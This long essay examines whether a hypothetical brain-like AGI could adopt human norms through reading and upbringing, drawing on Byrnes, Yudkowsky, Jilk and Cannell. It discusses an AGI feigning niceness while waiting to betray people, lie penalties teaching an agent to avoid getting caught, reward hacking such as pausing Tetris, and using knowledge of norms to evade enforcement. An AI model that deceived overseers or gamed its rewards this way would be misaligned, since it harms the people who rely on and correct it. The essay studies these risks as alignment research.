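# Whether a brain-like AGI could acquire human concepts and norms by reading and upbringing

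## What a brain-like AGI is and how it would learn from people

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, including work nobody prepared it for. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that uses the learning and planning principles of the human brain. It would keep learning for as long as it ran. It would plan with a model of the world built from experience, and the goals it developed would depend on a reward system that its engineers wrote. No such machine exists, and nobody yet knows how to write its learning algorithm. People who reason about it draw on neuroscience, game-playing programs and what they know of human beings.

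Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, develops the idea of brain-like AGI at length in the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He thinks its closest existing relative, at least for safety, is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains that he does not mean a copy of a particular person's brain, a network of simulated spiking neurons, or a program found by evolution-style search, and that he does not assume the machine would have human-like drives. He thinks such a machine is possible because of the human cortex, which *Foom & Doom 1* describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Humans did not need rockets on the African savannah, yet people with the same brain design later built them. This is a fair argument that some algorithm of this kind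 works, but it does not show that anyone will find it soon, and Byrnes is openly unsure about his own forecast of 5 to 25 years for a superintelligent version.

Many AI researchers think the detour through the brain is unnecessary. A sympathetic essay about Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk concedes that his picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, reach general intelligence on their own. If somebody does build a brain-like AGI, could it learn human concepts and norms as children do, from books, conversation and a guided upbringing, and would it then care about the norms or only know them?

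### One cycle of learning

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve only through learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn and supplies the drives and the reward. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, people and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but a person's brainstem gives reward for social status and a squirrel's for burying nuts. In a machine, engineers would write the steering subsystem and could give it any drive they liked, such as one to increase the balance of a certain bank account.

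This division is a disputed theory. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think the cortex has far more specialised machinery built in than Byrnes allows. The Asterisk essay calls the theory far from validated in its details, but cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly what one would expect if evolution had specified the steering part in detail and left the rest to learning.

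A hypothetical example shows how the parts would work together. A brain-like AGI is building shelves in a workshop beside a carpenter who is looking for a screwdriver, and the AGI has one in its gripper.

The world model is the learned part that predicts what will happen. It first predicts that the carpenter will keep searching and grow annoyed, and that she will stop if somebody hands her the screwdriver. The machine can hand it over or carry on with the shelf. The value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will lead to, scores each plan, and the machine acts on the higher-scoring one. The reward function, the built-in rule that scores what happens to the agent (or, in brains, what the animal is thinking), then gives a reward that depends entirely on what the engineers wrote. If the rule gives reward when a person is pleased, handing over the screwdriver brings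 reward. If it counts only finished shelves, the carpenter's thanks bring none, though she may still be useful for getting shelves finished. Finally, the world model adjusts where its predictions were wrong, and the value function adjusts where the reward, or the outlook for reward, differed from its estimate.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward, has a standard formula for that last adjustment, the temporal-difference error:

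δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the agent's situation, s′ is its situation a moment later, and r is the reward it received in between. V(s) is the value function's estimate of all the reward still to come from s onwards, and V(s′) is the same estimate made from s′. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less than near reward. The surprise, δ (delta), is the reward received plus the discounted new estimate, minus the old estimate. The agent then adjusts its old estimate by a fraction of δ, using the rule V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where the fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives the same two equations as an account of how animals learn, since the activity of some dopamine neurons closely follows δ.

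Suppose the machine values standing there with the screwdriver at 2. It hands the tool over and no reward arrives, but the carpenter now clears the bench that the machine needs, and the new situation has a value of 5. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0 + 4.5 − 2, or 2.5. With α at 0.1, the old estimate rises from 2 to 2.25. It rises before any reward arrives because the machine has reached a situation from which it predicts more reward. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from rewards to whatever reliably comes before them. A word of thanks or a workshop rule could gain value this way even though the reward code doesn't mention it.

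Engineers write the reward function before the machine has learned anything, so they cannot know where in the world model the concept "the carpenter is pleased" will end up, or whether it will be there at all. Brains have the same problem. A scientist who blunders in front of a colleague she admires feels shame, although no inborn circuit contains the concept of a scientist. Byrnes's proposed solution, as the Asterisk essay explains it, is a large set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps or crying, from the cortex's current activity. In time, the learned concept alone can trigger the inborn reaction. Nobody has confirmed the details in the brain or turned them into a working program.

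### What a language model does with the same material

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. For a stretch of text c, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Developers then adjust its internal weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as they can, averaged over the whole corpus:

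L(θ) = −log p(x | c; θ)

where x is the token that in fact came next and p is the probability the model had given it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss at that point is about 0.69; if it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds these up over every position in a sequence, and *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) writes the same loss as an average over text sampled from the corpus.

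Unlike the temporal-difference error, this formula has no reward term r, so it doesn't measure whether anything went well for anyone. A brain-like AGI could use the same loss in its world model, and if it read the same books as a language model, it might become just as good at predicting the next word. The two differ in how they use the prediction. To generate text with a language model, we sample a token from its predicted probabilities, add it to the text and run the model again. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes pretraining and generation as complementary uses of the same model. The model's predictions are its outputs, so if it has learned that people who step on a stranger's foot usually write "sorry", it will write "sorry" in that context.

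In a brain-like AGI, predicting that the carpenter will apologise and apologising are separate operations that send different signals to different places. The machine will apologise only if a plan to do so gets a high enough score. Byrnes concludes from this that observation alone does not produce wants. People who hold other positions in the debate have to answer this claim or find a way around it.

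### Concepts, known norms and motives

"Learning human values" can mean acquiring a concept, knowing a norm, or adopting that norm, and a machine could do some of these without the others. For example, someone who has the concept of a promise can tell a promise from a forecast or a threat, and can recognise when somebody has broken one. Someone who knows the norm knows that people in a given community believe one should keep promises, roughly when they make exceptions, and what they think of those who break promises without an excuse. An anthropologist can know all this about a community without intending to live by its rules.

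An agent can know a norm and comply with it without being moved by it. A norm has motivational force for an agent to the degree that it influences the agent's choices for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. For someone who keeps promises because a reputation for reliability is good for business, the norm itself has little or no force. In everyday life he may be impossible to tell from a person who cares about the norm. The two behave differently when breaking a promise would be advantageous and nobody would find out, so good behaviour under observation is rather weak evidence about motive.

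A brain-like AGI would store concepts and known norms in its world model, which can hold "people here think one should keep promises" in the same way that it holds the boiling point of water. Its motives would come from its value function and ultimately from its reward function. Byrnes thinks that some people already know norms without being motivated to follow them. He describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known who could correctly answer quiz questions about justice and honour but felt no pull to act on the answers. Knowing a couple of such people is weak evidence for a general claim about minds, but it is enough to make the separation between knowledge and motive plausible.

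### Reading, watching and correction

Culture could reach such a machine by at least three channels, and they do not carry the same things.

Reading is an easy way to acquire a great deal of knowledge, including knowledge of norms, since people constantly write about what others should and should not have done. But a book cannot react to its reader. Any reward the machine gets while reading comes from its own reward function, perhaps from a curiosity drive, and need not depend on whether the machine adopts the norms it reads about.

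By watching people, a brain-like AGI could learn things that are rarely written down, such as how close to stand and how long to wait before interrupting. But it would have to translate what it sees into its own actions, because seeing someone else's arm move is not a command to move its own. Songbirds solve a similar problem when they learn to sing. According to the Asterisk essay, a young bird listens to a tutor, stores a template of the song and then practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the template or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, this error signal goes quiet. Song is a narrow skill, and a norm is much harder to store as a template. Still, the bird copies its tutor because it has an inborn drive to do so, as well as having heard the song.

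Teaching and correction differ from both because another person responds to what the learner has just done. Some of that response is more information ("we don't do that here, and this is why"). Some of it can also act as reward or punishment, if the learner's reward function is sensitive to it. A machine whose reward function isn't sensitive to disapproval learns the rule and who scolds, but misses what a child who minds being scolded learns beyond the rule. Conversation is part reading and part correction.

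A learner that ignores people would learn nothing through any of these channels. Byrnes suspects in *Two subsystems* that a brain-like AGI would need an inborn drive to attend to human speech or human activity, at least early in training, because undirected curiosity might otherwise lead it to study things like the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have a similar drive to attend to faces. Byrnes thinks such a drive would be easy to build, since a program that recognises human speech would be enough, but he says that nobody knows how to write a drive to be kind.

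### The human-text advantage, and four positions

The human-text advantage is the claim that language models are easier to align (to get to behave as people intend) because predicting human text gives them human-like behaviour as well as knowledge. Byrnes accepts this claim for the language models of 2025. When one of them does something skilful, he says, the explanation is 99 per cent that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances, and the model picks up decent behaviour from the text along with competent behaviour. He supports the figure with an example he admits is made up, in which the chance of producing a certain hard proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training to 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on feedback and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining then supplies 47 of about 49.5 factors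 of ten, which is closer to 95 per cent than 99. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to the idea that pretraining has a lasting effect, citing work in which models drifted back under further training towards tendencies they had picked up earlier. Byrnes also allows that his rule of thumb might fail if reinforcement learning comes to account for more of what models can do, and that the human-text advantage would then shrink.

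On his account, a brain-like AGI would not have this advantage. But if it could absorb culture too, by reading what language models read and growing up among people, it would know at least as much about human norms as a language model does. The remaining difference would be in how values come to motivate behavior. A language model's predictions are its outputs, so it can pick up the habit of acting on a norm as it learns to describe the norm, whereas in a brain-like AGI the norm has to become motivating through reward and value. How much the human-text advantage matters in the long run depends on whether anyone can make that process reliable.

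There are four positions on whether a brain-like AGI could acquire human norms through reading and upbringing. Byrnes thinks reading and watching would teach the machine norms but not make it want to follow them, because its wants come from its reward function. A more hopeful position is that he is right about reward, but upbringing would work if engineers first built in human-like social drives, such as pleasure at a friend's happiness or at winning a friend's approval. Others doubt that inborn drives explain so much even in humans. They think people learn most of their values from culture, and that a machine that learned as people do could learn those values too. The fourth position is that a system that predicts people well enough may come to behave like them without any special drive to do so.

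## The view that reading gives knowledge of norms but no wish to follow them

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could read everything people have written about right and wrong and come away with no wish to act on any of it. His fullest argument for this is in *Foom & Doom 2*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a brain, predicting what another person will do and commanding one's own muscles are different operations.
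2. Seeing an action therefore doesn't produce the same action in the observer. People imitate others when they want to.
3. What people want traces back to reward, past or present.
4. So watching people, or reading about them, teaches an agent what is the case, including what people want and disapprove of. It doesn't teach the agent what to want, unless its reward function already responds to such things.

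The first step in the argument is to distinguish predicting the carpenter's apology from apologising. Byrnes illustrates the difference with speech in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a February 2026 restatement of the case. A listener's brain predicts the sounds arriving at the ears, while a speaker's brain sends commands to the larynx, and no simple rule converts one into the other.

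A language model doesn't face this problem. Its predictions are its outputs, so it needs no reason to imitate what it has read. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", to remind his readers how odd it would be in an animal. It is easiest to see in a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. If a user asks a base model for the largest island in Indonesia, it may produce more quiz questions and then tell the contestants to hand in their answer sheets, because text containing such a question might well continue that way.

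Byrnes argues that people copy each other because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. His evidence is that they copy selectively. You become more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does. A mechanism that turned observation straight into behaviour would make you copy both. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because a copying reflex with a filter on top would produce the same pattern.

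Replying to a reader of *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gave two reasons why one person might imitate another. I may want an apple, see you take one from the cabinet, and go to the same cabinet. Or I may admire you, so that something starts to seem like a good idea because you want to do it. Any agent with goals can imitate for the first reason. On Byrnes's account, the second depends on human social instincts, which a machine would have only if its engineers had put them there.

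### Ahmed in the queue

To show what observation alone teaches, Byrnes asks readers to imagine being a person with no inborn social drives who sees Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed is there, and something about what he wants and believes. She also sees that he gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody is bothered, so she learns what happens to people who stand there.

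She now knows that she could join the queue too, and what would follow if she did. But whether she joins depends on whether she likes ice cream, and that was settled before she noticed Ahmed. In Byrnes's terms, she has learned only "is" facts, which she can use to act on an "ought" that was already in place and might move her (ice cream is good).

On this view, knowing what is in Ahmed's mind does not make an observer want to act as he does. Hunters work out what an animal wants and fears so that they can kill it, and soldiers do the same with enemies. Byrnes compares watching Ahmed to watching water go over a waterfall, which makes nobody want to jump off a cliff. He grants that an observer can learn far more from Ahmed than from the water, but in both cases the observer gains only data.

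Most people, by contrast, care about fitting in, so they judge the people in the queue as they look. They might think that Ahmed looks sad, poor guy, or that only losers buy ice cream here. Byrnes thinks this happens so reliably that people see the observer without social drives as a strange exception. In his view, we should expect a mind to be like hers unless something has been added to it.

The example helps separate knowledge from motive, but it assumes part of what is in dispute. Someone who thinks people learn most of their values from culture can accept everything Byrnes says about the observer without social drives and still deny that her difference from an ordinary person is inborn. The example also covers only a single glance at a stranger, so it doesn't show how twenty years among people would affect her.

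### Kind parents and hidden machinery

People have long proposed making an AI kind by bringing it up kindly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue at length that advanced AI could be dangerous, replied to them in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from the plot of an old television show that someone had described to him. A spaceship's crew capture an alien ship that can dematerialise. Their captain pries a lever from its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. A real lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled is still on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thinks parental kindness is like that lever, and the machinery it controls is in the child.

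He argues that people overlook the inborn machinery for responding to upbringing because nearly every child has it. They notice upbringing itself because some homes are kind and others are cruel, and children turn out differently. This is a good point about evidence, because studies that compare children can show how much differences in upbringing matter among beings who all have the machinery, but not what the same upbringing would do for a being without it.

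Yudkowsky borrows an analogy from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense cold and trigger the coat's growth. Somebody who moves the animal to a cold place and watches the coat grow might conclude that the cold alone caused it. He says culture is similar, since a fish raised as a Mormon or a lizard sent to college would lack the machinery to respond to it.

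Children also do more than copy what surrounds them. In Yudkowsky's example, children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages with little grammar end up speaking a creole, a full language with its own grammar. (Linguists disagree about how much of that grammar is inborn.) Yudkowsky thinks children probably also have inborn tendencies to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, and to test limits by being naughty. An AI would have none of these responses unless someone programmed them in. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips would still have that goal after being brought up by loving parents, because nothing in it responds to love as a child does.

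The fish example is poor evidence for the claim about motives. A fish can't understand a sermon, so its failure to become a Mormon doesn't show whether a sermon it understood would have moved it. A brain-like AGI would understand the sermon. Animals that learn readily from others, such as hand-reared wolves and chimpanzees, are a closer test of Yudkowsky's claim.

His claim that unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on a kind upbringing is also doubtful. A program that prints one particular novel has to contain the novel, but a program that copies whatever text it receives can be a line or two long. Similarly, a response that depends on the environment may be simpler to build when the environment supplies most of the content. Human norms are like the novel in this respect, because they are detailed and full of exceptions. In language models, for example,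 the training rule is one short formula, and nearly everything else comes from the text.

Yudkowsky can reply that someone still had to build the copying mechanism. I think the part of his argument that holds up is that how far upbringing shapes a learner depends on how the designers made it respond to upbringing. The developers of language models did build a copying mechanism. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI wouldn't contain one, so kind treatment would have to affect its motives through reward.

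### Pushing in

Suppose an agent can wait its turn in a queue or push in. Call the value of waiting 0. Pushing in saves time, which is worth 1 to the agent, but other people may disapprove and someone may punish it. The value of pushing in is then

V = 1 − w·p − c·q

where p is the chance that others disapprove, w is the weight that the agent's reward gives to their disapproval, q is the chance of punishment, and c is what the punishment costs the agent. The agent pushes in if V is above 0.

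The agent then reads a few hundred novels, advice columns and angry letters to newspapers. It learns that people mind queue-jumping far more than it had supposed, and its estimate of p rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The first four rows of the table show the effect of this change when there is no punishment. The last two rows show an agent that gives disapproval no weight but can receive a punishment, which it values at −3.

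| Agent | Its estimate | Value of pushing in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, no punishment | p = 0.2 | 1 | pushes in |
| w = 0, no punishment | p = 0.8 | 1 | pushes in |
| w = 2, no punishment | p = 0.2 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | pushes in |
| w = 2, no punishment | p = 0.8 | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 | waits |
| w = 0, c = 3 | q = 0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | waits |
| w = 0, c = 3 | q = 0.1 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | pushes in |

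The agents with w = 0 and w = 2 learn the same amount from their reading. But each increase in p lowers the value of pushing in by w times that increase, so reading doesn't change that value for the agent with w = 0. For the agent with w = 2, the same books lower the value from 0.6 to −0.6, so it waits. Byrnes's position therefore allows that reading can improve conduct, since someone who already minds what others think may behave much better after learning what they think.

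The agent that faces punishment waits whenever q is above one third. In a well-policed canteen it would wait every day, and an onlooker could easily mistake it for a considerate one. Byrnes has this kind of case in mind when he rejects the idea that if an agent gains from following norms in 95 per cent of situations, it will also follow them in the other 5 per cent. He thinks people find that idea natural because they have social drives.

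If p is the chance that somebody really will disapprove, then p is 0 whenever nobody can find out, and even the agent with w = 2 pushes in. Many people still hold back in that case. To describe them, p would have to be the chance that others would disapprove if they knew, and the reward would have to depend on the agent's own thought of their disapproval. A reward function based only on how people react can't do this. Byrnes's proposed social drives are an attempt to specify a reward function that depends on that thought.

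### Which step carries the weight

The argument begins with the difference between hearing and speaking, but that difference matters less for a brain-like AGI that communicates only by text. It reads and writes words, so it can trivially turn a word it predicts into one it writes. If it didn't imitate automatically, that would be because its designers had it choose each output by its value, and they could design it differently. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Foom & Doom 2* that if something like MuZero becomes the route to AGI, developers will probably use language models as components of it. Such a machine might inherit some tendency to imitate. Byrnes's conclusion applies to a machine with no such component, partly because of how he defines a brain-like AGI.

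The claim that people imitate only because they want to has a different weakness, because it can fit almost any observation. Byrnes allows the want to be unconscious and indirect, and it is hard to think of an act of imitation that this wouldn't cover. People hardly want to yawn when someone else yawns, but he could call that a reflex and exclude it. The claim would be more informative if he could name in advance a kind of copying that would count against it.

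This view depends mainly on the claim that wants trace back to reward. If it is true, a machine whose reward function takes no account of people can't acquire a concern for them by reading. But wants can trace back to reward indirectly, so reading could still affect them. Suppose engineers penalise a machine whenever it takes other people's tools, so that it comes to give a low value to any plan it classes as taking what belongs to someone else. Later it reads that people regard a place in a queue as belonging to whoever has waited for it. If its world model now groups queue-jumping with taking tools, the low value may carry over. Reading would then have made the machine less inclined to push in, without any change to its reward function.

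Byrnes accepts that a learned value function can depart from the reward function in new situations. He thinks this matters less than people suppose for a machine that never stops learning, because once it acts, the resulting reward corrects the estimate. If pushing in saves the machine time and brings no penalty, it will learn that pushing in is fine. He makes exceptions for actions that can't be undone and for agents that deliberately avoid finding something out, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted. A machine that already disliked pushing in might refuse to try it for a similar reason. So a norm picked up indirectly could last in principle, but I wouldn't want to rely on it, because continued learning from a reward function that didn't support the norm would constantly tend to weaken it.

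A reader of the essay raised a more direct objection, based on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's theory that people absorb many of their mental tools from the culture around them. His example was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, which infants show at around 8 to 12 months. They don't seem to learn it for a reward, he said, so perhaps children absorb kindness in the same way. Byrnes doubted that culture teaches object permanence, and cited a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if they had it. Even if the reader is right about infants, object permanence is a piece of knowledge. The example is consistent with Byrnes's view, because he holds that the world model acquires knowledge by predicting, without reward.

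Kindness is a harder case for the reader, because people have alternatives to it. Byrnes replied that there is no culture on Earth where people are kind and honest because it has never occurred to anyone to be otherwise. People choose to be kind each time, based on what they want. The reader conceded the general point but asked whether early imitation might help form lasting social drives. That seems to me the better question, and the argument from prediction and muscle commands doesn't answer it. Both sides can agree that wanting something depends on reward and still disagree about how much of what adults find rewarding is innate.

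### What the argument leaves to the engineers

Nothing said so far requires w to be zero, and most engineers would presumably like the machine to care what people think. To conclude that the machine would care about nobody, Byrnes needs both the claim that wants come from reward and his claim that nobody knows how to write a drive to be kind, a problem he works on himself.

His main reason is that the obvious methods reward the wrong thing. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives the example of a rule against lying. Reward code can penalise only the lies that someone detects, so the lesson "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". In the queue example, the engineers meant to raise w but raised c instead. A person pressing a button to show disapproval would run into the same difficulty, since they would press it only after noticing something to disapprove of.

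Byrnes cites DeepMind's 2020 collection of cases as evidence that reward-trained programs exploit such gaps. One program, PlayFun, avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game indefinitely. Cases like this show that a program will pursue what the code rewards when that differs from what the programmer intended. But they come from simple programs in small worlds and can't show that a better reward function is unattainable, and Byrnes doesn't think it is. He takes ordinary people as proof that a reward system can lead people to care about each other, and he thinks evolution specifically shaped the human reward system to do this.

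He also argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways: by imitating people, or by searching for actions that bring about a future it wants, which he calls consequentialism. A brain-like AGI wouldn't imitate, so it would have to search, and an agent that searches by any available means is ruthless unless something in its wants prevents it. One commenter asked how he knew there were only two ways, and another replied that nobody has got any other way to work in decades of trying. A third pointed out that people learn a lot from being surprised, which seems to be neither imitation nor search, and that they interpret new experience through values they already hold. This is a fair description of people and may well matter for how stable a good character would be, but it doesn't explain where an agent without any such values would get its first one.

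Byrnes claims that, without new alignment techniques, a future AGI that seems nice is almost certainly pretending while it waits for a chance to betray people. This goes further than the argument that reading gives no motives. An agent with w = 0 has no objection to harming people, but to betray them it would also need a goal that harming them would serve and a realistic chance of success. Byrnes argues for those separately, from what he expects powerful reward-trained planners to be like. One can therefore accept the argument about reading and still think he is too confident about the betrayal.

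### An agent that knows the norms very well

Byrnes doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to misunderstand people. It might even learn what offends them, and which rules they take seriously, better than most people do. But Byrnes thinks a version of the trouble in old stories about genies who take wishes too literally will return, because engineers write reward functions in code, and the code will shape the machine's wants whatever the engineers meant by it. The machine could understand what they intended and still want what the code rewards.

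Knowledge of norms would still be useful. An agent that doesn't know what people disapprove of can't be moved by their disapproval, however large w is. If someone found a way to make a machine care, it would learn from its reading what to care about, and the engineers wouldn't have to write out every rule of human conduct.

Without a wish to follow norms, the machine would use its knowledge of them for whatever goals it has. One reader of the 2026 essay suggested that if people really are as ruthless as some commenters think, then laws and norms already restrain ruthless minds remarkably well and might restrain artificial ones too. Another commenter answered that laws barely restrain human sociopaths, even though sociopaths are bad at getting around them, and wouldn't restrain an AGI that was good at it. The queue example shows roughly how quickly deterrence weakens as punishment becomes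 less likely. With w = 0, the penalty has to exceed 1/q to deter the agent, where q is the chance of punishment. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2 when that chance is one half, 10 when it is one in ten, and 1,000 when it is one in a thousand.

Reading can lower q as well as raise p. Novels, court reports and memoirs describe which rules people enforce, when they overlook violations and how others have escaped blame. Byrnes notes that some attempts to teach psychopaths empathy seem only to have made them better at faking it. In the last two rows of the table, the agent waits at q = 0.5 but pushes in at q = 0.1, and reading could have lowered its estimate by that much.

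## The view that upbringing works once human-like social drives are built in

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, because an adult's mind would be much harder to write directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be fairly short.

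Turing proposed that a teacher train the machine with reward and punishment signals. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it had done just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. He realised that such signals carry very little information, so he wanted other channels, such as a language for giving orders. He tried this on a small child machine and taught it a few things, but thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

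A machine taught in this way has a reason to please its teacher only while the teacher controls the signals. It is like an agent that dislikes punishment but gives no weight to disapproval. Later proposals build more into the machine before teaching begins. Stefik and Price (2023), of the Palo Alto Research Center, describe "developmental AIs" that would start with innate competences and then learn from their surroundings and from people. To adopt norms, a machine would most need some built-in concern for the people who teach it.

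### Drives first, then a family

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued for this view in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). By "neuromorphic" they mean a machine that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They think reasoning from human behaviour is appropriate and even crucial for this kind of machine, though it is risky for most kinds of AI. They want engineers to work out the basic drives behind human social behaviour, install them, and only then raise the machine in a loving family. Such drives come before concepts and language, so the machine could respond to the family's kindness from the start.

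They also suggest that drives which promote social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities. That would be convenient, because nobody could then build a very capable machine of this kind without making it sociable. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes treats curiosity as possibly essential to intelligence but puts kindness to friends in a separate category. His view seems more plausible. A machine may well need to find people interesting in order to learn from them, but, like a con artist, it could be interested in people without being kind to them.

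Jilk later restated the idea in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, arguing that people have thousands of years of experience in raising children and about a century of research on it, but no experience with an alien kind of mind. He doesn't think the people who raise an AGI could choose its adult goals, any more than parents can. The best they could hope for is that one of its lasting goals would be to preserve humanity. Jilk even counts this openness as an advantage, because a person with one simple, uncontested goal looks to him like a sociopath. That argument is weak, because someone's motives can be rich, changeable and hard to put into words and still include no concern for other people.

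One reader asked Jilk why the machine would respond to a caring home as a well-behaved child does. The built-in social drives are supposed to make it respond that way, but nobody knows how to write them. Another reader pointed out that a mind could be very close to a typical human mind and still have paranoid delusions, which it would elaborate at enormous speed.

One of the four co-authors no longer shares the optimism expressed in the paper. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, this co-author still endorses much of its reasoning, but gives two reasons in a comment for thinking the approach inadequate. First, human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the machine probably won't have them. Second, people behave well partly because of the society around them, and an AGI wouldn't be in the same position in that society even if it had those instincts. The second problem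 is more serious because progress in neuroscience wouldn't solve it.

### Growing up in a simulation

Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, proposed in *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022) that developers should raise the agents in a simbox, a sealed simulated world whose inhabitants don't know that it is simulated. Its designers would leave out all knowledge of computers and modern technology, so the agents couldn't work out what they were or how to get out. Developers would observe how altruistically the agents treated each other, keep the designs that did best, and try again with improved versions. "LOVE" stands for learning other's values or empowerment, where empowerment means roughly how much a person can bring about.

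This plan is attractive because engineers could start with a rough copy of the brain's mechanisms for empathy and improve it by trial and error, instead of having to get it right the first time with a machine that lives among people.

Byrnes responded the same year in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He and Cannell largely agree about how the brain learns, but Byrnes wants to understand how drives and experience combine before anyone relies on the result. He hopes sandbox testing will provide additional evidence of safety but doubts it would be sufficient.

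An agent raised in a simulated village, having never heard of a computer, has never had the chance to copy itself or rewrite its own reward function. If it is kind to its neighbours, that is evidence about its drives, but it doesn't show how the agent will behave once it learns what it is, or whether it will be kind to people outside the simulation, who may not look or sound much like anyone it grew up with.

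### From her approval to its own norm

Byrnes summarizes his version in a formula he calls somewhat oversimplified: appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience equals an AGI with prosocial goals and values. In 2024, after years of work on how these instincts operate in people, he proposed a sketch of the brain circuit. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) discusses what engineers might do with it.

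In this sketch, the brain generates reward when a person thinks about someone else's feelings. The kind of reward depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and on whether their feelings are about the thinker.

| | They feel something about the world | They feel something about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is pleasant to me and their suffering unpleasant | Approval Reward: it is pleasant when they think well of me and unpleasant when they think badly of me |
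| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is pleasant to me | Provocation Reward: it is pleasant to annoy them |

Byrnes doesn't write this as an equation, but a crude one shows how the parts fit together:

r = f · a · e

Here e is how good or bad the agent thinks the other person feels, f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and a is how strongly the thought of that person stirs the agent. Byrnes links a to physiological arousal, and he thinks people want someone's approval in proportion to it. If the thought of the carpenter stirs the machine four times as much as the thought of a passing customer, her "well done" will be four times as rewarding as the customer's, and her opinions will shape the machine much more.

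He would leave the bottom row of the table out of an AGI, which in this equation means fixing f at +1. He thinks sympathy for victims would be enough to make the machine stand up to bullies, so it wouldn't need spite. But on his account, people register another person's feeling by briefly simulating it, so a machine that could never feel spite might fail to recognise it in others.

Suppose the machine admires the carpenter, who hates it when people leave tools lying about. One evening the machine puts the chisels back in their rack, and she notices and is pleased. The machine sees that she is pleased with it, and that thought brings reward. The plan of racking the chisels then gains value through the same learning rule that raised the value of handing over a screwdriver.

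Then the carpenter goes away for a week. The machine considers leaving the chisels out and imagines her displeasure at seeing them. This is unpleasant even in her absence, because the reward depends on what the machine thinks she feels. Imagining her pleasure at finding a tidy bench is pleasant, and Byrnes thinks this is where pride comes from. With repetition, the pride attaches to the machine's picture of itself as someone who looks after tools. The carpenter's rule is then the machine's own norm, because it motivates the machine even when nobody is there and nothing depends on it. Byrnes thinks the same drive explains why people seek credit, avoid blame and enforce norms on others.

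In the queue example, Approval Reward would keep p, the chance of disapproval, at 0.8 even when nobody is looking, because imagined disapproval counts too. If imagined disapproval weighs as much as real disapproval, w is still 2, the value of pushing in is −0.6, and the machine waits. If it weighs half as much, w is 1, the value is 0.2, and the machine pushes in. The two choices have equal value at w = 1.25, so the machine waits only if imagined disapproval weighs more than 62.5 per cent as much as real disapproval. Nobody knows what this percentage would be for a machine, or how to set it.

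Byrnes wants Approval Reward in the machine partly to restrain Sympathy Reward. A machine with sympathy alone would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might achieve this by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward gives it a reason to respect people's objections to this. He argues that there must be some intermediate strength at which sympathy matters without overriding everything else, since at one extreme it has no effect and at the other it takes over. That is a reasonable guess, but he concedes that it doesn't help much if nobody knows what that strength is.

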